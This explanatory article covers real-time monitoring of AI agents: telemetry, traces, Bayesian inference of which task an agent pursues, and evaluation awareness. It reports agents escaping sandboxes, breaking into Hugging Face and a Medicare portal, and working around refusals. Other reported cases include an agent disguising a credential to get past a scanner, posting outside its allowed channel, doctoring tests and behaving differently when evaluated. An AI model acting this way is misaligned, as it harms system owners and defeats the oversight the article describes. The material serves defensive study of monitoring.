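# Monitoring what frontier AI agents do, in real time, and working out which tasks they are pursuing

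## What monitoring an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out with a software tool and reading the result before choosing the next. Companies use agents to write and repair software, search the web, analyse data and do other work that people would otherwise have to do. The Indian Express describes monitoring an agent as watching its actions as they happen instead of only inspecting the finished work. The aim is to notice when an agent is doing something nobody asked for, while someone can still stop it.

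In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all admitted that some of their agents had tried to get into websites in ways that went beyond their instructions. Since 23 September, OpenAI has disclosed that its agents gained unauthorised access to Australian and US government sites, among others, and has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. Investigators had to work out afterwards, from the records, what the agents had done and what they were trying to achieve. Monitoring means trying to work this out while the agent is still running.

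### One small job, step by step

Suppose a programmer at a company that sells concert tickets asks an agent to fix a failing test. A test is a short program that checks another program. This one runs the company's refund function on a ticket that cost 19.99 euros. The test passes if the function returns 19.99, but the function returns 19.00. The programmer tells the agent to find the cause, fix it, and leave the payment settings alone.

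An ordinary program surrounds the model and runs the loop. It sends the model the instruction and a list of tools for running commands, reading files and editing files. The model first writes some reasoning text, its chain of thought, about looking at the failure before changing anything. It then writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format, to run the test. The model cannot run anything itself, so the program executes the command, adds the output to the text and sends the whole text back, now including the error message. The model uses further tool calls to read the file with the refund function, edit a line that cuts off the cents and run the test again. When the test passes, the model writes a closing message to the programmer. The loop ends because this message contains no tool call.

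An agent's transcript contains the instruction, the reasoning, the tool calls and the results, in order. The computers it works on separately record which processes started, which files changed and which network addresses the machine contacted. These records, called telemetry, don't depend on what the agent writes, so their contents can differ from the transcript's. In this job, the transcript shows that the test ran and succeeded. The telemetry might also show a connection to an outside server, because the test fetched a file when it started.

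In a large code repository (the store of all a project's files), the agent might start a second agent to look for other places where the code drops the cents. This subagent has its own loop and transcript. Someone who reads only the first agent's transcript will see the request and the answer, but not the steps in between. The company might also run the whole job in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, so that a mistake damages a copy of the code rather than the live ticket shop.

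A monitor is any person, program or AI model that examines this activity and can raise an alert. It can be a simple rule that sends a warning when the agent opens the payment settings, or a second AI model that reads the transcript every few steps and judges whether the agent's actions fit the instruction.

The agent could make the test pass more quickly by changing the test's expected amount from 19.99 to 19.00. Its closing message, that the test now passes, would be true whether it did this or repaired the refund function, so a programmer who read only that message would accept either. The agent's steps would show whether it edited the refund function or the test. An agent that edited the test was assigned the task of repairing refunds but pursued the task of getting rid of an error message.

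A person could read the transcript of this job in a few minutes, but much of what agents now do can't be reviewed that quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that the persistence that makes long-running models useful on hard problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's reconstruction puts the break-in more than thirty hours after the agents first escaped their sandbox, though Diario TI's *OpenAI* says no independent check of that account has been published. The thirty hours is elapsed time for a large group of agents, and an ordinary job may be far shorter. Roughly 700 agents took part, which adds to the amount of activity to review. OpenAI's review of its recent incidents covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000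 a day, according to The Indian Express, and the company uses AI to sift the material because people cannot read it all.

### Who can watch, and where

Agents run in four settings, and the people who are able to watch differ from one to the next.

Only the developer is normally present during training. Much of the training of agents is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the process strengthens the behavior that scored well. At this stage the developer knows least about how the model will behave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company therefore relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training than it does later, and that it trains its frontier models without live internet access. Diario TI reports that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation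 and every environment in which the model can use tools.

Whoever tests an agent, whether its developer or an outside organisation, can also monitor it during the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has described a basic arrangement in which one AI system reviews each action an agent proposes, pauses the evaluation if the action looks harmful, and passes the case to a person. But OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends, for the internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the Hugging Face incident began.

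Next, the developer's employees give the new model practical work. The company can see nearly everything the model does, because it owns both the model and the computers that the model acts on. OpenAI reports that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Outsiders can see this internal use only if the company invites them. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which give them access to some internal resources, including monitoring systems, as each evaluation requires. Apollo's team of six will spend four months on questions such as whether models have tried to subvert their developer during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the terms fall short of the employee-level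 access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Once customers use an agent, the developer can examine the text that passes through its model, but it may have no view of what happens on the customer's own computers, which the customer can examine. According to Diario TI, OpenAI described its monitoring system in October as covering part of external use, with adjustments. In November the company wrote that it monitors frontier models across most internal and external settings, which is still not all of them. When agents from two companies negotiate or exchange data, no single company can see the full picture, Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express, because half of the activity takes place on someone else's system.

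### Monitoring, restriction and explanation

Restricting an agent means limiting what it can do. In the refund example, the company could withhold the tool for editing payment settings or cut the sandbox off from the network. Unless the agent gets around it, such a limit works whether or not anyone is watching. Monitoring doesn't prevent anything by itself. It produces an alert, and a person or a program then has to block the action, pause the agent or take away its access.

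OpenAI treats monitoring and containment as separate layers of protection, so that one can catch what the other lets through. For example, in September 2026 a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. It got out through a gap in the restrictions on DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites. OpenAI's monitors flagged the connection, and the company paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened the containment.

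Monitoring also differs from interpretability research, which tries to explain how the computations inside a model produce its output. A monitor doesn't need such an explanation to raise an alert about the doctored test. It only has to detect that the agent edited the wrong file. The two fields do share some tools, such as activation probes, which are small classifiers that detect patterns in the model's internal numerical states that tend to accompany trouble. They can flag a session even when nobody can say what the model was computing, and OpenAI uses them as the first stage of its monitoring.

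### Why tests before release do not replace observation

A developer tests a model before release by giving it prepared tasks and scoring what it does, then uses the results to help decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. If these tests predicted behaviour in real use well enough, there would be less need to watch every deployment.

One obstacle is that developers cannot place a model in every environment it might meet. OpenAI acknowledges this in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), and concludes that any set of tests is a proxy. In the summer of 2026, its employees began limited use of a model trained for long-running tasks and saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures seen in real use, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and only then restored limited use.

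A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and act differently because of it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's models did this in some scenarios, and may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to the company's 2026 Risk Report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The usual worry is that tests then make a model look better behaved than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a follow-up to a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute that involved an Anthropic model, explains that if a model identifies a test of its alignment and then behaves well, the result is weaker evidence about situations that it does not take for tests. In that investigation's simulated environments, most of the models considered, in a majority of runs,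 whether the internet services they reached were simulated.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how well six models respect warnings in a safety test and in real work. In tests of this type, an agent working through a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. The real-work examples came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and were situations where agents had faced a comparable decision. All six models had lower success rates in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

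Hsu and Arnesen's proposed explanation is that a model's behaviour depended on what it thought the test was about. References to being evaluated appeared in the models' reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases in real use. Agents succeeded in 46.1 per cent of all attempts. The rate was 61.3 per cent when their reasoning correctly identified the objective as respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent when it identified the objective as resisting prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A warning in the middle of a tool result can look much like this kind of attack, so an agent trying to resist hidden instructions has a reason to ignore it.

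Those figures are correlations, but Hsu and Arnesen also tested the effect of changing what the agent was told. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that beliefs about the objective can affect test results, but it does not show how much of the gap they explain. The researchers acknowledge that the matching of test cases to real cases was approximate. If the warnings in everyday coding work were clearer or easier to obey, some of the gap would be unrelated to awareness. Six models are also a small sample. The test was still informative about real use, as OpenAI notes that the models that scored better on it tended to do better in production too.

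The direction of the gap also varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post that peralice (2026) calls very tentative, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was given a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut, which it took in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. This may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's result better than it first appears to, because the added line hints at what the test measures as well as revealing that it is a test. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws, so a developer who relied only on the purpose-built test could have formed too good an opinion of the model.

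So a test can err in either direction, and its score alone does not show which. Developers are trying to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a simulation in which models identify their setting as an evaluation about as often as they do in production, unlike in traditional tests. But OpenAI has cautioned that models can recognise even a simulation built from real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent, and that an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Agents are especially hard to simulate realistically because each step of their work depends on a tool response. The refund repair needed four such responses, but for a job that lasts many hours, a simulation has to invent many more and keep them all consistent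 with one another, whereas in real use the tools return real results.

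## Telling which task an agent is pursuing from what it does

In the refund repair, a programmer can tell a real fix from a doctored test by looking at which file the agent edited. In most jobs, each step the agent takes, such as opening a page, reading a file or running a command, is consistent with several tasks, so a monitor has to infer the task from how the steps fit together.

An *action* is one thing the agent does through a tool, such as editing a file. The *assigned task* is what somebody asked and authorised the agent to do, including any limits, such as repairing the refund function without changing the payment settings. The *pursued task* is what the agent's behaviour actually works towards. One way to identify it is to ask what the agent would do if something got in its way. If someone locked the test file, an agent pursuing the repair would keep working on the refund function,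 while an agent pursuing a clean test report would look for another way to make the error go away. A *lasting goal* is an aim that persists across many sessions with different assignments.

Knowing one of these doesn't settle the others. Changing the expected amount in the test is the right action if the ticket cost 19.00 euros and the test was wrong, so that edit alone doesn't reveal the pursued task. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut once has departed from its assigned task, but it may have misread an instruction, so the shortcut is weak evidence of any lasting goal. An agent with a lasting goal that its developer would reject could still do every assigned task faithfully for as long as that served the goal. From a single session, a monitor can at best estimate the pursued task.

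### Reasoning from actions back to tasks

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, write the assigned task as x and the record of a session as a list of pairs, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂) and so on, where each a is an action and each o is the result that came back. The agent chooses its next action from x and the list so far. Task inference runs in the opposite direction. The monitor has x and the list, and estimates the probability of each candidate task g:

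P(g | x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) ∝ P(g | x) × P(a₁ | g, x) × P(a₂ | g, x, a₁, o₁) × …

The bar means "given", and ∝ means that the monitor calculates the right-hand side for every candidate task and then scales the values so that they add up to 1. The first factor is the prior, the probability of the task before the agent has done anything. Each later factor is a likelihood, the probability that the agent would take that action at that point in the session if it were pursuing g. The results of the agent's actions have no factors, on the assumption that a web server's reply depends on the request and not on the purpose behind it. They still matter because the probability of the next action depends on them.

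Psychologists and planning researchers studied this kind of inference before language-model agents existed. For *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with several possible destinations, and asked which one it was heading for. Their model assumes that the figure plans roughly rationally. For each destination, the model calculates how likely such a planner would be to make each move. It then uses Bayes' rule, the formula above, to calculate how likely each destination is given the moves. These probabilities were close to people's judgements.

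*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) shows how to get the likelihoods from existing planning software, which searches for the series of actions that reaches a goal with the least effort. For each candidate goal, the method compares the easiest plan that includes the observed actions with the easiest plan that doesn't. The goal explains the actions well if the plan that includes them is easier, and badly if they would be a large detour. For an agent that means to repair refunds, reading the file with the refund function saves effort, while opening the customer database is a detour.

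The comparison carries over to language-model agents, since a monitor can assess which task would make the observed steps sensible, but much of the rest doesn't. A maze has a handful of destinations and a known set of moves, each taking a known amount of effort. An agent that can run commands has an almost unlimited choice of actions, and nobody can list every task it might be pursuing. These agents also make mistakes, such as opening irrelevant files and repeating failed commands, so a detour is weaker evidence of a hidden purpose than it would be from a near-rational planner. In practice an AI monitor produces its verdict without calculating any of the factors in the formula, but the formula is still useful for seeing what the verdict depends on.

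### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. A company asks an agent to collect some published statistics. The monitor compares two tasks the agent might be pursuing, which are collecting the data within its authority and getting the data by any route. It gives the second a prior of 1 per cent. A website then refuses a request, and the agent tries another route. It does the same after a second refusal later on.

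| What the monitor has seen | Likelihood if the agent seeks data by any route | Likelihood if it stays within its authority | Probability of "any route" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 1% |
| A refusal, then another route | 0.6 | 0.05 | about 11% |
| A second refusal, then another route | 0.5 | 0.02 | about 75% |

After the first refusal, "any route" scores 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 and "within its authority" scores 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, so "any route" has 10.8 per cent of the total. The harmless explanation is still well ahead after this first workaround because harmless sessions are so much more common to begin with. After the second workaround, multiplying by the next pair of likelihoods gives 0.003 and 0.00099, which raises the share for "any route" to 75.2 per cent and makes it the more likely explanation.

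The calculation assumes independence, meaning that once the task is fixed, the first workaround does not change the probability of the second. This is doubtful, because some agents are persistent by habit, and one that has tried a permitted alternative after one refusal will probably do so again after the next. If such an agent tries again with probability 0.3 instead of 0.02, the final figure is about 17 per cent. The formula allows for this by making each likelihood depend on everything that came before, but whoever applies it has to know how large that effect is. The final figure also depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.1 per cent, the original likelihoods give 23 per cent.

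### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model, running as an agent during internal training and evaluation, accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It had been assigned an ordinary research task, which according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

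Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the breach between four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time. The agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI later wrote to Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, that the model had found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files, and had created a small test file and read it back. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said blocks had told the agent "no" and it had found a way around them.

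This case resembles the worked example, with two refusals and two workarounds, but the two workarounds are not equally strong evidence of the agent's task. Anyone who fails to find a figure at one agency tries another, so the move to the Medicare portal hardly separates the two candidate tasks. The agent's actions at the portal matter far more, and for a time the facts about them were disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived copies of the site's code sent visitors to an entry point that needed no login. The same code contained internal file names, and the site had for years written chart images to its own server whenever someone asked for a chart. If that was all that happened, an agent staying within its authority would have done the same, and the monitor should barely change its estimate.

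Three days later OpenAI published its own account and an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it accepted that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Anews reported that OpenAI also said the model had examined source code and taken unauthorised actions that let it reach non-public material. A visitor merely following the site's directions would be unlikely to do this, but when Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the activity logs that would let outsiders check. OpenAI had said in a notice on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later account said the model had accessed them.

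The published facts fit an agent that kept looking for the figure it had been told to find but stopped following the limits on how to get it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patient records, so the task it pursued probably had the same subject as its assignment and differed in the means. A monitor that compared only the topics of the agent's activity and its assignment would have found that both concerned Australian medicine spending.

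Nobody drew this inference at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (quoted in Information Age). The government hadn't noticed the breach either, and Albanese said the investigation would ask why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

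### The limit a monitor checks against

Chetan Arora, a security specialist at Monash University, argues that a monitor should have treated a refusal followed by another attempt as a red flag. A refusal is a useful moment to watch because what an agent does next should depend on which of the candidate tasks it is pursuing. Before the refusal, both agents in the worked example would be reading the same public pages.

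But agents run into refusals constantly, and many workarounds are fine. If a journal's website is down, fetching the same article from the author's own page is good research. To distinguish this from what happened at the Medicare portal, a monitor needs a definition of where the agent's authority ends. Arora calls this the "delegated-autonomy boundary" and told The Indian Express that a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against. He expects companies that deploy agents without writing this boundary down to end up checking them against a vague idea of good behaviour.

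Much of the agent activity that researchers traced on US government websites falls into that vague area. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that used aggressive methods to collect public data. This activity stopped short of hacking, except for two rudimentary, failed attempts, one on a US site and one on a Canadian site. The agents often used sites in unintended ways and sometimes broke explicit usage policies, but the researchers found no case of them obtaining non-public information. If their instruction was only "find this figure", there is no answer to whether they exceeded their authority. A monitor could answer that from the record if the instruction was "use pages open to the public, follow each site's usage policy, and report back if a site refuses you".

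A stated limit also simplifies the inference. The monitor can sort the candidate tasks into those that respect the limit and those that don't, then add up the probability of the second group, without having to decide which of countless tasks the agent is pursuing. A task that involves breaking into a server to get the statistic belongs in the second group, whether the statistic is for the assignment or for some other purpose.

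### What a sequence of actions reveals

When an agent has been given a clear limit, a single action can be enough to tell which task it is pursuing. The long-running internal model that OpenAI took out of use in the summer of 2026 had been working on a public benchmark, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions tell entrants to submit results as a GitHub pull request, which is a public proposal to change a project's code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then opened the pull request. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up on that part of the job. A rule against posting anywhere but Slack would have identified the pull request as forbidden,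 and the hour of attempts before it would have given advance warning.

In another case, the same model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to recover their private solutions from the system that scored the answers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and put it back together later. OpenAI observes that each step in such a series can look acceptable even though the series leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A program may have good reasons to handle pieces of text or assemble a string. Only someone who saw the block, the disguise and the reassembly in order could tell that the agent was trying to get past the scanner. In this case the model also said so openly, to the user and in its reasoning.

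The monitor that OpenAI added before restoring access follows the sequence as it grows and checks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and lets the session continue if the alarm was false. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had earlier misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

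This is encouraging but modest evidence. OpenAI gave no detection rate, the set was small, and the replayed model didn't always attempt the same misbehaviour again. The company also rated the severity itself, and one of the misses was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop, had it not timed out before running. In another, for no good reason, the model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. thezvi called these incidents "not so great" and objected that the safeguards mostly catch attempts without removing the motive to make them. An operator can use a sequence monitor to see what an agent is pursuing in a given session. If session after session shows the same disregard for limits, that is evidence of a more lasting tendency, which pausing each session does nothing to change.

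Outside researchers have shown that the order of an agent's actions can reveal things the outcome does not. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that OpenAI's contacts with three Australian agencies appeared to be "entirely normal", since only public information was involved. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines public records from a free service for scanning web addresses, which agents had used to get around restrictions on their own access. According to a summary in Help Net Security, *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026), the agents first tried to download a file from one of the three agencies, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and probed its site for weaknesses after getting errors. The site's firewall stopped both attempts,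 and the agents then fetched the file from a server meant for testing the site. Because the file was public, someone who checked only what the agents obtained would find nothing wrong, but the order of their requests shows that they were looking for a way in.

The researchers found the same order at two American data providers. They found a milder version in a case from 6 March, in which an agent seeking Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried more elaborate methods as each one failed. The repetition makes a one-off misunderstanding less likely. The agents' ultimate goals are unknown because the scanning service recorded their requests but not their instructions.

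### Required actions that never happen

Some failures involve no suspicious action. Suppose a company asks an agent to restore missing invoices from an encrypted backup. The agent decrypts the backup into a temporary file and restores the invoices. Every step is legitimate, but the agent finishes without deleting the temporary file, so another job on the same computer can read the customers' financial records. Feng and colleagues, who devised this scenario to train a monitor, call such required but missing steps obligations.

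Whether an agent has failed an obligation depends on how far the job has progressed. The agent needs the temporary file while the restoration is running, so deleting it then would be a mistake. The file's presence is a failure only once the agent has finished without deleting it. To detect this, a monitor must track the file, have a record that the job requires deleting it, and check at the end that the agent did so.

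Feng and colleagues looked at how often this happens in SusVibes, a set of programming tasks that test whether an agent's code works and is secure. Among runs in which the code worked, 56.92 per cent of those with GLM-5.3 contained an unfulfilled obligation and 30.00 per cent a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60 and 33.52 per cent. In one of the DeepSeek runs, the agent added a "remember me" option to a backup program and stopped when the tests for that feature passed, without making the server reject expired logins. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned these labels, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The SusVibes tasks are also built to expose insecure code, so they will show more such failures than everyday work does.

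The researchers then built a test for monitors from 240 agent runs, half of which had unfulfilled obligations. Two experienced software engineers reviewed the labels. The best existing model found 48.97 per cent of the obligations. A monitor the researchers trained for the task found 57.52 per cent, and identified the complete set in 21.67 per cent of runs. Models did worse when an obligation arose early in a run or when a run had several, both of which become more common as jobs get longer.

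If an agent fails to do something its task requires, that is usually poor evidence that it was pursuing a different task. An agent that leaves a temporary file behind may have been pursuing the task its user gave it, but carelessly. A monitor that looks only for signs of a wrong purpose would miss the omission, so checking that the agent did what the job requires is separate work.

### Finding the tasks of very many sessions

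Everything so far concerns one session, or a few that someone has already picked out. A developer with millions of sessions also needs to find out which tasks its models are working on, including tasks nobody thought to list as candidates.

The usual approach is to summarise interactions and group similar summaries. Anthropic described an early system of this kind, Clio, in 2024. An AI model wrote a short summary of each conversation with the company's assistant, Claude. Software converted each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings had similar numbers, and used these numbers to group them. An AI model then named each group and sorted the groups under broader headings. Analysts could see what people used the assistant for without reading individual conversations. They could also see patterns that no single conversation would reveal, such as a set of accounts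 all producing spam for search engines.

More recent work looks for what went wrong in a conversation as well as what it was about. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI applied to ChatGPT conversations. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, assess whether the assistant's actions caused this, and write a diagnosis with quotations as evidence. AI models then group the diagnoses and summarise each group. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Nobody told the judges which faults to expect, yet the groups reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which is some assurance that they reflect real behaviour. More capable judges did better on a labelled test set.

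The method needs adapting for agents. It starts from the user's mood, and a person chatting with an assistant reacts every minute or so, but an agent on a ten-hour job may hear from nobody until it has finished. Refused requests and permission errors could serve as the starting point instead. The summaries would also have to cover how the agent worked. "Fixed a failing test in the refund code" fits both an agent that repaired the code and one that doctored the test, so the two sessions would be put in the same group.

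People outside the company that runs the agents can also do this grouping. A volunteer's October 2026 post in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes a possible new agent task, searching historical newspapers, based on requests that passed through the address-scanning service to five newspaper archives. The model and its operator are unknown. Such a record can suggest what the agents were pursuing, but without the assignment nobody can tell whether they had strayed from it.

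A developer does have the assignments, so it can also use the groups to estimate the priors that the worked example assumed. If agents doing public-data research break into servers in one session out of a thousand, a monitor should start from 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent. The rate is uncertain because it is based only on the cases that someone found.

### Shared actions, drift and divided work

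Two tasks sometimes call for exactly the same actions. An agent copying a customer database to make a backup behaves identically to one copying it to send elsewhere until the copy is complete. Until then, each action is equally likely under both tasks, so the probability of each task stays at its prior however long the monitor watches. By the time the actions differ, the second agent may already be sending the data. The agent's stated reasoning may separate the tasks earlier, though relying on it has its own problems. Otherwise, the company has to rely on a limit that applies whichever task the agent is pursuing, such as blocking its access to outside servers.

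The task an agent is pursuing can also change during a session. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. An agent that has forgotten a limit may take the same actions as one that disregards it, although the remedies differ. thezvi doubts that forgetting explains much of what the long-running model did, since a model that searches for a way out of its sandbox still knows the sandbox is there. Arora describes a slower drift, in which an agent gains access to more and more tools and systems. No single step looks like an incident, and nobody reassesses whether the agent's original task still calls for that access.

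Drift can mislead a monitor that assumes one fixed task per session. Suppose, again for illustration, that the agent in the worked example first takes a hundred harmless steps, each 0.9 times as likely if it is seeking data by any route as if it is not. These steps push the probability of that task below one in a million. The two workarounds then raise it only to about 0.008 per cent, and the monitor raises no alert. If the monitor instead allows a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step that the agent switches to seeking data by any route, the probability settles at around 1 per cent during the harmless steps, and the same two workarounds raise it to about 75 per cent. Similarly, in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's first experiment, the version of their model that let the figure change its destination midway best matched people's judgements.

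When several agents divide a task, each agent's part may look harmless. Arora said that none of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face break-in looked suspicious individually, and that the danger emerged only at the level of the group. Suppose ten agents each take one step that is 1.5 times as likely if they are all working on a forbidden joint task as it is otherwise. A monitor that judged each agent alone would raise the probability of the joint task from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, a change no monitor would report. If it combined the evidence from all ten steps, treating them as independent, the probability would rise to about 37 per cent.

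That calculation assumes that the ten agents belong together. Outside researchers had to infer this from circumstantial evidence. Thousands of requests to the address-scanning service targeted many of the same data sources as a group of agents already known from another website, and the requests stopped on the same day as that group's activity there. A company can link its own agents more reliably if it records which agent started which, and which exchanged messages or files.

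## Logs and traces: the record of an agent's actions

A monitor can infer an agent's task only from records. Even the small refund repair can leave records in five places: the agent's own text, the software running the loop, the computer, the network, and the systems the agent logs in to. Records further from the agent's text tend to contain more about effects and less about reasons.

### The transcript

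The program that runs an agent's loop already holds the transcript, so saving a copy is easy. The transcript is also the only record that contains the agent's reasons. When a session grows too long for the model to take in, many programs replace the older text with a summary, so a company that wants the full history has to save it separately.

If an agent's command starts a test, and the test starts twenty other programs, the transcript contains only the command and whatever the test printed. If one of those programs changes a file without printing anything about it, the change won't appear in the transcript.

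### Traces of model and tool calls

Searching thousands of transcripts as plain text is slow, so engineers also record an agent's steps in a structured form first developed for web services. A *span* records one operation's name, its start and end times, any error, and which operation started it. The spans of one job form a tree called a *trace*. In the refund repair, the top span covers the whole job, and below it are five spans for model calls and four for tool calls. Software can use these ten spans to calculate how long each step took. It can also search across traces for every job in which an agent edited a file and then ran a command.

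This works across products only if their makers use the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, has published *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which uses *invoke_agent* for starting an agent, *chat* for a call to a model and *execute_tool* for a tool call. A span should include the agent's name, version and identifier where available, along with an identifier for the conversation. But the messages and the agent's standing instructions are recorded only if someone opts in, and without them a trace may show only that the agent edited a file.

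The messages are left out for a good reason, because they often contain customers' data. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, argue that a format for agent traces needs privacy protection from the start, including rules on who may read the records and how long a company keeps them.

The conventions are still changing. According to a company blog (Greptime, 2026), the AI conventions changed in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. The additions include the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting models to tools) and a count of the text a model generates while reasoning. In May 2026 OpenTelemetry still classed the conventions as "Development", its label for work that is not yet stable.

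Companies can nevertheless buy or download tools that collect this data, such as LangSmith, Langfuse and Arize Phoenix. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026), a preprint from a software company, describes these tools' data collection as mature because they can log every prompt, response and tool call. Srikumar and Nguyen write that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the scale companies now use them. Both can be right, since a company can record its own agent well today, but a bank whose agents use several suppliers' systems has to combine records held by different companies. Those companies don't share the records and may not use the same format.

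### Processes and files on the machine

To open a file, start another program or connect to the network, a program must send a request, called a *system call*, to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. Software that records system calls can therefore capture what a command did as well as what it printed. Falco and Tracee, two established open-source tools for this, predate the current wave of agents. Many such tools use eBPF, which lets engineers run small, checked programs inside the kernel without changing the software being monitored.

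The kernel also tracks which program started which. If the agent's program starts a command shell, which starts a test, which starts a helper program, a recorder can link all of them into one tree. A busy computer produces many events unrelated to the agent, and the recorder can use the tree to keep the agent's events and discard the rest, even if the agent uses a tool that nobody expected.

System calls don't record the purpose of an action. An agent writing a script to analyse ticket sales and one writing a script to steal tickets both open a file and write text to it. Another limit is that the company can collect these events only on computers it controls. If an agent asks a supplier's server to change a booking, the company's machine records the outgoing request but not what happened on the server.

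### Connections, name lookups and web requests

Firewalls and routers can log the time of each connection, the two addresses and how much data went each way. DNS servers can log which website names a machine looked up. A proxy, a server that forwards web requests, can log which sites an agent visited. If the company has set up the proxy to decrypt traffic, it can also log the exact pages and what the agent sent to them. Network logs are among the oldest tools in computer security, and OpenAI uses them as one layer of its monitoring system.

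Without decryption, a network log records the size of a transfer but not its contents. It may not identify the agent either, because fifty agents behind one proxy can share an address. When a tool runs on the model developer's computers, as some web search tools do, the customer's network log records a single connection to the developer, however many sites the agent visited.

Storing every record is expensive, so network engineers often keep only a sample. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of logging one packet (a small unit of transmitted data) in every 1,000, and suggest that companies monitoring agents will also have to be selective. Sampling at this rate is good for finding large transfers. But if packets are chosen at random, a connection of 40 packets, enough to carry a password or a short customer list, has about a 96 per cent chance (0.999⁴⁰) of leaving nothing in the log.

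### Logins and permissions

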